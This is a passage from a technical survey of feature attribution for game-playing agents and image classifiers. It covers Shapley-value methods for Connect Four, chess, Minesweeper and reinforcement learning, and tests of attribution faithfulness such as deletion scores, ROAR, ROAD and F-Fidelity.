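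King safety is less than a quarter as important for the network as for the hand-written function. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has probably found a better way of judging the king's safety. In positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was winning, the hand-written function often exaggerated the danger of an immediate check, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. A low value therefore means that the network's output does not follow Stockfish's old formula for a concept, but it may follow a different version of the same concept.

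Their method also shares the main drawback of conditional Shapley values, which is that it can credit a concept the network ignores. If a network counted only material, and passed pawns had a correlation of 0.6 with material, passed pawns alone would explain 36% of the variation and material would explain all of it. The Shapley values would be 0.18 and 0.82, so passed pawns would get almost a fifth of the credit. The results also describe the network's behaviour over a whole dataset. They can show that material usually matters more than mobility, but a player who wants to know whether the knight on e5 is worth keeping needs a method that works on one position.

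## Hiding information instead of removing pieces

Deleting a black queen from a chess position measures how the game would go without it. An analyst can instead leave the queen on the board but hide it from White. The two changes can give the queen attributions with opposite signs. If the output is White's expected result, deletion usually gives the queen a negative attribution because White does better once it is gone, while hiding usually gives it a positive one because White does better when the queen is visible.

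Hiding information leaves the position intact, so no coalition creates an illegal or unreachable position. The problem is now that the player must choose a move with part of the board hidden, which most game-playing programs have never done.

### Connect Four with hidden colours

Wäldchen and colleagues dealt with this difficulty by training agents on boards with some disc colours hidden. Their network receives a Connect Four position as three grids, which mark the first player's discs, the second player's discs and the empty cells. To hide a disc's colour, they erased the disc from the first two grids. The third grid still shows its cell as occupied, so the network can tell which columns are full.

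They trained three agents by self-play, each a single network without search. The first always saw every colour. For the second, they hid a random share of the colours on each turn, anywhere from none to half. For the third, the share ranged from none to all. Each agent then saw the full board and played 1,000 games at each of three levels against Monte Carlo tree search, a program that picks moves by simulating many continuations:

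| Simulations by the opponent | Trained with all colours visible | Trained with up to half hidden | Trained with up to all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97.2% | 79.3% | 68.4% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 66.0% | 46.9% |
| 2,000 | 91.0% | 49.7% | 32.8% |

These win rates show that agents play worse when they have to learn to cope with missing colours. The second agent was still a capable player, and the researchers could not beat it. Given the positions from a game between two perfect programs, it chose the optimal move 39 times out of 41, as often as the fully informed agent, while the third agent did so 29 times. This was only one game, though, and the win rates clearly separate the first two agents.

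Wäldchen and colleagues then hid colours while the agents played. The fully informed agent was strongest at first, but it fell towards the level of random play as more colours were hidden. The second agent stayed better than random even with every colour hidden. Most attributions explain models like the fully informed agent, which have only received complete inputs. Coalition values from such a model would mostly reflect its failure on incomplete inputs.

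For the agents trained on hidden colours, the coalition value needs no removal rule beyond the one used in training. Let $a^*$ be the agent's preferred move on the full board and $x^{(S)}$ the board that shows only the colours in $S$. Then

$$v(S) = P\big(a^* \mid x^{(S)}\big)$$

is the probability that the network gives to the same move when it sees only those colours.

Hiding a disc's colour does not always remove the information. The players alternate, so on a board with 20 discs each side has ten, and anyone who sees 19 of the colours can work out the last one. A perfect reasoner would therefore lose nothing when only one colour is hidden, however important the disc. It is not known whether the networks learned to count this way.

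### Finding the three discs that win

For most positions, nobody knows which discs a network relies on, but when a move wins by completing a line of four, the three discs already in that line are the obvious reason to play it. Wäldchen and colleagues collected 500 self-play boards on which the agent had at least 90% confidence in a winning move. They counted how many of the three highest-ranked discs belonged to a line that the move completed.

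They estimated Shapley values from about 26,500 random orders per board, enough to put each estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 99% probability. For the agent trained with up to half the colours hidden, they used only comparisons in which at least half the colours stayed visible. With these partial Shapley values, they found at least two of the three discs on at least 75% of the boards.

Using all the comparisons, as the Shapley formula requires, gave worse results. That is unsurprising for the second agent, which had never trained on boards with more than half the colours hidden. But the third agent's results were also worse, even though it had trained on every level of hiding. Wäldchen and colleagues investigated and found that once more than half the colours were hidden, the third agent's move probabilities were essentially random on many boards.

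They attribute this to the training rewards. With few colours visible, no move is clearly best, so the rewards do little to determine how the network spreads its probabilities. Training included a small bonus for spreading them evenly, but it was too weak to ensure this. The network might give column 3 a probability of 0.9 on one such board and column 5 the same probability on a nearly identical one. Revealing an irrelevant disc can then change the coalition value greatly. In the full Shapley formula, about half the weight falls on coalitions with fewer than half the colours visible, so this noise affects about half the calculation.

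An input can be part of the training distribution and still get an arbitrary output. Classifiers trained on masked inputs have less of this problem, because the usual losses penalise unjustified confidence. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training the network to estimate the result of the game instead, since "about 50%" is a well-defined answer even on a board without colours. They also suggest an "I don't know" option that scores better than a wrong answer, but they tested neither idea.

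Leaving out the small coalitions avoids the noise but changes the attribution. Suppose a board has ten discs, six of which each reveal the right move on their own. Every coalition of five or more discs contains at least one of those six. If the calculation uses only those coalitions, adding another informative disc never changes the result, so all six get zero credit. The full Shapley formula gives each of them one sixth of the credit.

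Beechey and colleagues make this criticism of the Connect Four study and add that the restriction breaks the Shapley axioms. The second claim is too strong, because Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the partial values keep symmetry, linearity and nullity. They lose only efficiency, which means the attributions no longer add up to the difference they are meant to explain.

The sampled Shapley values also did worse than four methods that need less computation. These methods pass a signal backwards through the network, and they found the three discs much more often. One was the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in each input entry. Another was DeepShap, a fast approximation to Shapley values that compares each layer's activity with a baseline. DeepShap did so much better than the sampled values that it can't have been approximating them closely, so its success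 is no evidence that Shapley values work well here.

The test covers only boards where the game is about to end. A network could also detect a winning move from something other than the three discs, and an attribution that correctly showed this would score lower.

### A tournament between explanations

Wäldchen and colleagues also compared the explanation methods in games of Connect Four. Each side consisted of a masker and a player. On every turn, the masker saw the whole board, used its explanation method to rank the discs by their importance for the agent's preferred move, and revealed the colours of the top half. The player, always the agent trained with up to half the colours hidden, then chose a move from this partial view. A method that ranks the crucial discs highly should lose fewer games.

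Every pair of methods played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. The field included seven published or new methods, a masker that ranked discs at random and one that revealed the whole board. The best group was DeepShap, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient with altered rules for passing signals backwards) and the optimiser from the bird-picture study, which searches directly for a small set of discs that preserves the move. The plain gradient and two other backward methods did less well, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last. The comparison did not include sampled Shapley values.

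In one illustrated position, the agent had correctly blocked the opponent's line in the second column. When it saw only the discs ranked highest by one of the weaker methods, it moved elsewhere and let the opponent win.

The optimiser tied for first place in the tournament but did worse than the sampled Shapley values at finding the three winning discs in the 500-board test, so the two evaluations measure different things. Wäldchen and colleagues report that the optimiser often kept discs that suggested the right move for some other reason. Those discs are good enough to win with, but they would mislead a reader about why the agent made its move.

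### Trained masks for chess

In Connect Four, the researchers hid colours at random. Hammersborg and Strümke, who rejected perturbation for chess, trained a second network to select what to hide. This masking network takes the whole position as input, encoded as 12 grids, one for each of the six piece types on each side. It gives every entry $i$ a probability $P_i$ of staying visible. A random draw then keeps or erases each entry, and the chess network receives only what is left.

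The two networks train together to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_i P_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for revealing information. A larger $\lambda$ hides more of the board, usually at the cost of accuracy. After training, the probabilities form a map of the board that shows which pieces the chess network needs to see.

Hammersborg and Strümke describe the map as guaranteed to highlight all the information that the model uses and nothing else. The first part holds in one respect, because the chess network cannot read an entry that the mask has erased. The second part isn't guaranteed, because the network may receive a piece and ignore it, which the penalty discourages but doesn't rule out.

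Even the first half has a gap, because the choice of what to reveal can carry information. Suppose the masking network reveals the pawn on a2 only when the black king is on g8. The chess network can then use the pawn to determine the king's position, while the map marks the king as irrelevant. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge a problem of this sort, noting that the penalty seems to encourage somewhat adversarial representations and that the training may obscure information more than it removes it.

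Another drawback is that the map explains a different model. The masking network has to train together with the chess network, and training a strong chess network from scratch takes millions of games, so Hammersborg and Strümke trained a copy to reproduce an existing network's move probabilities from masked positions. The guarantee applies only to the copy, because the original was not trained to use few pieces and may use many that the copy learned to do without. Training was also often unstable, which they reduced by using a smaller masking network and a lower learning rate.

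Their examples show how much the maps depend on what the copy can infer. In a puzzle with checkmate in one move, the king about to be mated got a low importance. Hammersborg and Strümke suspected that the copy could infer the king's square from the rook beside it, a common arrangement after castling. The king's importance rose considerably when they moved it to a less usual square. A map like this identifies the pieces that the copy cannot infer from the rest of the board, so a piece with a low value may still be important to the move. In another puzzle, the map hid the bishop that had to make the winning move, and the copy apparently missed the move.

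The map also can't divide credit between interchangeable pieces. If either of two rooks is enough to identify the best move, the penalty is lower when only one is revealed, so the other looks irrelevant.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

An agent's choice of move, the result it achieves and its forecast of that result can depend on different features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that earlier work had confused these three. Their framework, SVERL, applies to any agent trained by reinforcement learning. The 2025 version, by Beechey and colleagues, defines a separate coalition value for each.

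Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$, and let $\hat V(x)$ be an estimate of its *return*, the total reward still to come. The coalition values for behaviour and predictions are averages over the states $X$ that the agent visits and that match the known features:

$$v_{\text{beh}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{pred}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

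The coalition value for outcomes, $v_{\text{out}}(S)$, is the return the agent would get if it acted on the averaged probabilities $v_{\text{beh}}(S)$ in this state and acted normally in all others. The state does not change, so the information hidden from the agent still affects its return.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vehicle that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, the routes to the left and right are equally short. At the second, turning right takes the vehicle off the map, and the return is −1.

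If the vehicle knows neither feature at the second junction, it could be at either one, so it turns left half the time. Its expected return is $\tfrac12 \times 9 + \tfrac12 \times (-1) = 4$. Either feature alone identifies the junction and restores the return to 9, so the two share the gain of 5 equally. The same calculation for the other cases gives these attributions, which apply to the arrow and the distance alike:

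| Junction | Behaviour (turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but doesn't affect how far it travels. The sign also lowers the predicted return from 8.5, the average over both junctions, to 8.

The distance gets as much credit as the arrow even though the vehicle follows only the arrow. Beechey and colleagues accept this known drawback of conditional values because these values avoid signs that don't exist, such as an arrow pointing right with a distance of 2 miles. They add that neural networks tend to use every feature to some extent, so unused features are rare.

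Applying SHAP to an agent's estimated return, as several earlier studies did, explains only the prediction and is misleading as an account of how the agent plays. In noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its estimated return is 0 in every position. All nine squares therefore get a prediction attribution of zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. Hiding the opponent's two marks, unlike deleting them, leaves the threat in place, so these marks get the highest outcome attributions because an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

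Knowing more can also make the averaged agent do worse. In one of Beechey and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses a small grid of numbered cells, losing 1 point per move and earning 10 at the goal. The best move is east in cell 1 and north in all the others. In cell 2, an agent that knows neither coordinate moves north six times out of seven, and its expected return is 6.83. If it learns only its vertical coordinate, which only cells 1 and 2 share, it moves east a third of the time and its expected return falls to 6.5. The vertical coordinate gets an attribution of −0.17 and the horizontal one +0.33. The return falls because the averaged agent chooses randomly among the moves the original agent would make in the cells it could be in. A player who had practised with partial information would not necessarily make this mistake.

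Averaging behaviour or prediction attributions over all the states an agent visits does not produce an overall ranking of features, because Beechey and colleagues prove that the average is always zero. The −0.25 and 0.25 in the table illustrate this. Outcome attributions do not have this problem. The 2023 paper also defines a version that hides a feature in every state at once. In the grid, this version assigns 1.43 to the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 to the vertical one.

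### A clue in Minesweeper

The largest example that Beechey and colleagues calculated exactly is Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 grid with two mines. The player opens squares one at a time, and each safe square shows how many of its neighbours contain mines. Each of the 16 squares is a feature, which can be unopened or show 0, 1 or 2. The game has about 175,000 possible states. A player who opens a mine loses 1 point and the game ends.

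In two successive positions, one opened square had the highest attribution for both behaviour and outcomes. Many visible numbers help locate the first mine, and because they can substitute for one another, each gets less credit. Only this square's number determines where the second mine is. This result would be hard to see from the agent's moves alone, and anyone can check it by working through the clues.

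The prediction attributions, by contrast, were positive for opened squares and negative for unopened ones, regardless of where the useful clues were. Positions with many unopened squares leave more doubt about where the mines are, so they usually have lower returns.

Some unopened squares with mines had negative outcome attributions in the second position, as if the agent would do better without seeing them. Beechey and colleagues guessed that seeing a square as unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They then calculated how much each square contributed to the probability of opening it. The contributions were positive, which supports the guess.

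The authors have reason to test such explanations, because a plausible one they gave earlier was based on the wrong numbers. In 2023 they reported that the vertical coordinate mattered more than the horizontal one in a taxi-driving task, and explained this with an argument about mistaken pick-ups. In 2025 they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two values. They say the argument was not entirely incorrect but considered only some of the feature combinations.

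### Learning to estimate the attributions

Exact calculation is impractical for problems much larger than this small Minesweeper grid. Each coalition value is an average over all the states, so a single explanation can require up to $2^{16} \times 175{,}000$ terms, or about 11.5 billion. FastSVERL, introduced in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025), replaces the exact calculation with trained networks.

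The first network estimates the coalition values. Like the surrogate of Frye and colleagues, it receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict what the agent would do with all of them visible. A second network takes a complete state and returns an estimated attribution $\hat\phi_i$ for every feature at once. It learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

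over many states and coalitions, with coalitions drawn in proportion to the Kernel SHAP weights. After training, one run of this network replaces the whole Shapley sum, and further training can update it as the agent's behaviour changes.

The estimates may not add up to the right total, so Beechey and Şimşek restore efficiency by dividing any shortfall equally among the features. If 16 attributions together fall short by 0.16, each one rises by 0.01, including those that should be zero. Because this adjustment always produces the right total, the total is not evidence that the individual attributions are right.

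Outcomes are harder to estimate because each combination of a state and a coalition defines a slightly different agent with its own return. Beechey and Şimşek train a single network that takes the state and the coalition as extra inputs and estimates the return for every combination. Getting training data is a problem because recorded games may contain few examples of an agent acting on partial information in the state of interest, and collecting new ones requires more play.

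They prove that sufficiently flexible networks would recover the exact values if training reached the best possible solution. The proof covers only states the agent visits, and real training may not reach that solution. In a large game, where most positions occur only once in the data, the first network could also memorise these positions, a risk Yeh and colleagues identified for surrogates.

### Solving the game again with less information

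An analyst can also define coalition values from the game itself, by setting $v(S)$ to how well the best possible player would do with only the features in $S$ visible. The Connect Four agents roughly approximate this, since they learned from rewards to play as well as they could on incomplete boards. SVERL instead averages what an existing agent does with full information.

In the road sign example, the two approaches give very different attributions. A new driver who trains without seeing the signs at the two junctions can learn to turn left at both. Left is correct at the second junction and harmless at the first, so the driver loses nothing, and both features get an outcome attribution of zero. SVERL gave them 2.5 each at the second junction. That figure describes how much the existing vehicle relies on the sign, while the zero means that a driver could do equally well without it.

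In a game with two players, the result also depends on what the opponent knows. Suppose a player must block one of two columns, the colour of one disc determines which, and blocking the wrong one loses. In past games, the left column was the right choice 80% of the time. A player who sees the colour always survives. Without it, there are three reasonable answers:

| How the player acts without the colour | Games survived | Value of seeing the colour |
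|---|---|---|
| Blocks left 80% of the time, the average of informed play | 68% | 32 points |
| Always blocks left, the best reply to past games | 80% | 20 points |
| Blocks each column half the time, against an opponent who knows the colour is hidden and can choose it | 50% | 50 points |

The first row uses SVERL's approach, and the other two come from solving the game again. The last row differs because an opponent who knew that the player always blocked left would put the threat on the right. Hiding part of a chess position turns chess into a game of incomplete information, like poker, in which good players have to be unpredictable. The analyst also has to decide whether the player remembers earlier moves, since a player who saw a knight move to f5 can work out what is there now.

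Beechey and colleagues considered retraining agents on subsets of the features but decided against it. Training may not settle on a stable strategy when important features are missing. Retraining would also reveal little about the original agent if that agent played badly or had learned from something other than rewards. With 16 features, it would require 65,536 separate agents unless a single network learned to handle every subset.

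When the solution is exact, the calculation doesn't use the original agent. A beginner and a world champion facing the same position would therefore get identical attributions, which describe how much each piece of information is worth to a perfect player.

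## Testing whether an attribution can be relied on

Researchers usually test an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes. Removing features makes the inputs unlike the training data, so the test has the same weakness as the attribution.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the two standard versions of this test for images. To compute the deletion score, they remove pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest-ranked, and record the probability of the predicted class after each step. If that probability is $p_0$ for the original picture and $p_k$ after step $k$ of $m$, the score is the area under the curve:

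$$\text{deletion score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

A low deletion score is good because it means the probability dropped early. Suppose a picture has four patches. Removing them in one order takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, then 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for a score of 0.275. Another order takes it from 0.9 to 0.8, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 0.55. The insertion score uses the same formula but starts from an empty picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a high score is good.

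Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and an attribution that correctly showed this would be marked wrong if it were compared with a person's outline of the car. But their test has to replace the removed pixels with something, and they warned that this can create false evidence. For instance, an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas can look like a balloon to a classifier. They therefore inserted pixels into a blurred canvas, which also gave every method a higher score. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained. Both scores remain in use, and Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) rely on them in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* as evidence that their new masks are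 faithful.

The two yes/no columns that always agree show how little a good score can prove. Take the models $h = x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2)$ again, explain the row (1, 1), and remove a feature by setting it to 0:

| Model | Output without the first feature | Output without the second feature | Ranking with the better deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | 0 | 1 | First feature on top |
| $k=-1$ | 1 | 0 | Second feature on top |
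| $k=4$ | −4 | 5 | First feature on top |

All three models give the same output on every real row, but the best ranking changes with $k$ because the test runs the models on the impossible rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Marginal Shapley values produce the better ranking in all three cases. Their good scores confirm that they describe how the model treats impossible rows, but not that this is related to its predictions on real rows.

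### Retraining after removal

When a classifier fails on a picture with missing pixels, the cause may be the lost information or the picture's being unlike the training data. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate the two, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) They replaced the pixels that the attribution ranked highest with the average colour in every training and test picture, then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measured its accuracy. If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall steeply, because even a network trained on the altered pictures can't recover the missing information.

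With 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the pictures being unlike the original training data. Under ROAR (remove and retrain), several popular methods, including the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of the picture did much better.

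Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and just the first four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four of the 16 features carry information about the label. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features, and $\varepsilon$ is separate noise for each. The worst possible ranking puts the twelve uninformative features on top. When features were removed in this order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone.

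Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, but the original model does use those twelve features. They share the noise $\eta$ with the informative four, so a linear model can use them to estimate the noise and subtract it. Removing them without retraining leaves the noise in place, while a retrained model learns to cancel it using the other four. ROAR therefore measures which features carry information about the label, while the simpler test imperfectly measures which ones the existing model uses.

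The difference between the retrained model and the explained one also causes trouble with duplicate columns, because a retrained lung-capacity model can use the column in inches when the one in centimetres is removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model from the explained one and may miss redundant features until all of them are removed. They recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal to look for a sudden drop.

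### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with a grey patch. The retrained network can then infer the object's side from the position of the patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good attribution a bad score.

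They describe this leak with *mutual information*, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the picture after filling them in. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third offsets the second to the extent that the filled-in picture hides the mask.

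In the left–right example, suppose both sides are equally likely and the attribution removes exactly the object. The background reveals nothing about the side, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the side, so the second term is 1 bit. If the object is replaced with a grey patch, the mask is visible, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling blends in so well that nobody can find the patch, the third term is 1 bit, the total is 0, and the network can do no better than chance.

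The leak also helps explain why two versions of the test often disagreed about which method was best. High accuracy counts against an attribution when the most important pixels are removed first but in its favour when the least important are, so the same leak lowers its score in one version and raises it in the other. Rong and colleagues found significant leakage with popular attribution methods on real images.

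The proposed remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. With this filling, the two orders of removal gave much more consistent rankings. Skipping the retraining then hardly changed the results and reduced computation by up to 99%.

But an attribution map can score better under ROAR or ROAD without being more faithful to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the effect to a bias towards blurry maps and found the same pattern with ROAD. When a smooth map outscores a sharp one, it is therefore worth blurring the sharp one and scoring it again before concluding that the smooth one is more faithful.

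### Fine-tuning on random masks

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the network after randomly removing up to a fraction $\beta$ of each input, without using any attribution. The network learns to handle missing pixels, but it can't learn to associate the shape of a gap with a class because the gaps are random. The same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method, while ROAR needs new networks for each.

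The test then removes only a random share $\alpha$ of the top-ranked features. If there are $n$ features and $s$ of them count as top-ranked, the number removed is

$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

rounded to a whole number. For a picture with 200 patches, of which 80 are top-ranked, $\alpha=0.5$ would remove 40 patches. With $\beta=0.1$ the limit is 20, so the test removes 20 of the 80 at random. It repeats this over many pictures and measures the loss of accuracy. A second version removes low-ranked features, which should do little damage.

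Zheng and colleagues checked their test, F-Fidelity, by adding more and more random error to an attribution method's output. Each version was worse than the one before, so the correct ranking was known. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did. The simple removal test sometimes scored completely random attributions above ones that matched the known explanation.

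Checking a test on deliberately damaged attributions is a good idea, and ROAR and ROAD would have benefited from it too. But the check shows only that F-Fidelity detects random errors, and real methods also differ systematically, for instance in how they treat related features. Even with the limit on removal, the gaps can differ from those in fine-tuning. In the example, a quarter of the highlighted patches are removed, although fine-tuning removed at most a tenth of the whole picture. If the highlighted patches are close together, that region is emptier than it usually was during fine-tuning. Like ROAR, F-Fidelity also runs a different network from the one the attribution explains.

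### How the baseline decides the winner

The choice of filling can determine which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using 11 fillings that included noise, single colours, local averages and pictures with some detail removed. The ranking of the methods changed so much between fillings that a researcher could pick one to favour a particular method.

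They prove that this happens even with linear models. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point (1, 5). Setting a feature to zero changes the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so the best attribution ranks $x_2$ first. Adding equal amounts of noise to the features changes the output three times as much for $x_1$, so $x_1$ should rank first. Occlusion is among the best possible methods under the first rule, and the plain gradient is among the best under the second. Neither is wrong, since occlusion measures what a feature contributes compared with zero and the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to it. An attribution therefore gets a better deletion score when it measures the same thing as the removal rule used for scoring.

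The rankings by insertion score were much more stable, but for a bad reason: the score favours methods that quickly make the picture look normal again, whatever the original filling. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each picture was by its distance from the nearest training picture in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the training data, while most of the deletion score came from pictures that were not. As *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains, deletion starts from the real picture, but insertion starts from an arbitrary one, such as a black image. The paper says the insertion score also favours spread-out maps.

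Whatever fills the removed part of a picture should hide the original information and keep the picture realistic. Picard and colleagues found that the existing fillings that hid information most effectively also produced the least realistic pictures. Generative models can fill gaps realistically, but they can also restore the removed information. Suppose a classifier identifies huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, a generative model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with more snow. The prediction doesn't change, so an attribution that correctly points to the snow fails the test.

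Their own filling is an image optimised for each network so that the activity entering its last layer is zero. It achieved a better balance than the other fillings. The measure favours it somewhat, because a picture with almost no activity at that point can't be very far from training pictures with low activity. The filling also ignores the surrounding picture, so partly filled images still contain visible breaks.

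### Checkmates with a known explanation

Board games allow a different kind of test because the rules determine which pieces matter. Mücke and Pfahler, in *Check Mate*, took 30 million positions from human games on Lichess, divided about equally into checkmate, check and neither. They gave each position a set of highlighted squares as a reference explanation. For checkmate, these are the squares holding pieces whose removal would end the checkmate. For check, they are the squares that legal moves start from or lead to. For positions with no check, they are the squares that the opponent controls.

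They trained a convolutional network to sort positions into the three classes, and it reached 99.02% accuracy on 10,000 positions that were not in its training data. They then compared its attributions with the references, mainly by correlation distance and Euclidean distance. Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation across the 64 squares, so 0 means perfect correlation and 1 means none. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. Feature ablation, in the table below, sets one input entry at a time to zero, which removes a piece. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, and Guided Grad-CAM combines guided backpropagation with a coarser map from one layer of the network.

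| Method | Correlation distance, no check | Correlation distance, check | Correlation distance, checkmate | Euclidean distance, checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.0163 | 0.6233 | 0.0485 | 10.22 |
| Input times gradient | 1.0455 | 0.6052 | 0.2807 | 4.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.0465 | 0.5767 | 0.3005 | 2.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.9528 | 0.4929 | 0.3939 | 29.27 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.9117 | not given | 0.3996 | 11.70 |
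| Guided Grad-CAM, first layer | not given | not given | 0.4097 | 3.01 |
| Plain gradient | 0.9206 | 0.5753 | 0.5341 | 14.17 |

Occlusion scored exactly the same as feature ablation, presumably because covering one entry at a time is the same operation as ablating it. The comparison did not include SHAP.

Mücke and Pfahler name Integrated Gradients as the method closest to the reference on checkmates, by Euclidean distance. But that distance depends on the units of the attribution, while the reference contains only zeros and ones. If six pieces are essential and a method assigns 6 to each of them and 0 to every other square, it has found the right pieces, but its Euclidean distance is about 12. A map of all zeros has a distance of only 2.4, which is better than the average for any method in the table. Correlation distance doesn't depend on the units, and by that measure feature ablation is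 the best method on checkmates by a wide margin.

Feature ablation's lead is partly circular. The reference highlights the pieces whose removal ends the checkmate, and feature ablation removes each piece and checks whether the network still predicts checkmate. If the network classifies every altered board correctly, the two must largely agree. The near-perfect match is therefore weak evidence that ablation is a better explanation method than Integrated Gradients. It is stronger evidence that the network usually classifies boards with a piece missing correctly, which its 99.02% accuracy on positions from real games does not guarantee.

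The reference also shares the main weakness of single deletions. If two pieces guard the same escape square, removing either one leaves the king in checkmate, so the reference may highlight neither. A Shapley attribution that divided credit between them would then score lower.

In positions with no check, the references consist largely of empty squares. Feature ablation always gives those squares zero because there is no piece to remove, and input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with the usual baseline of zero also give them zero. These three methods have the worst correlation distances in that column, while the methods that can mark empty squares do slightly better. The column therefore mostly measures whether a method can highlight an empty square.

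This benchmark has the same limitation as the Connect Four test based on completed lines, because a network could reach the right answer in a way that the reference doesn't cover. In one checkmate, for example, four gradient-based methods highlighted the king and the attacking queen but gave little weight to two pawns that were also essential. The methods may have missed the pawns, or the network may have learned that a queen so close to a king usually means checkmate. Removing each pawn and running the network again would help distinguish these explanations.

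### Asking the people who use the explanations

People's opinions of an attribution are not a substitute for testing it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight variants of Shapley values to 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews, judging whether cases such as card payments and loan applications were risky. Only the attributions on the screen differed between variants, and participants also reviewed some cases without an explanation.

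Participants rated each explanation clear or confusing and reported how confident they were in their decision. The table gives results for six of the variants as odds ratios. For clarity the comparison is with the average explanation, and for confidence it is with no explanation:

| Source of the absent features | Deletion score (lower is better) | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
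| Uniform draws from a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal draws | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal draws | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional draws | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Rows with a chosen range of model outputs | 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

If participants rated the average explanation clear half the time, an odds ratio of 1.52 would correspond to a clear rating 60% of the time, and an odds ratio of 0.57 to 36%. The zero baseline, which had the best deletion score, was rated the least clear.

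The clearest variant, joint-marginal, is also more likely than ordinary marginal draws to produce off-distribution inputs. When both height columns are absent, marginal draws take the two heights from the same person, but joint-marginal draws take them from different people, so the absent features can contradict each other as well as the known ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations that stick to the model's own logic may be easier to follow. But unrealistic inputs don't always make explanations clear, because uniform draws ignore the data and participants found the resulting explanations confusing.

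The joint-marginal variant's lead in clarity is also uncertain. The standard errors are 0.19 for joint-marginal values and 0.14 for conditional values, so the difference could be due to chance. Some of it may also come from estimation errors, because the study used trained networks to estimate the Shapley values quickly. These networks identified the most important feature correctly 82% of the time for joint-marginal values but only 63% for conditional ones.

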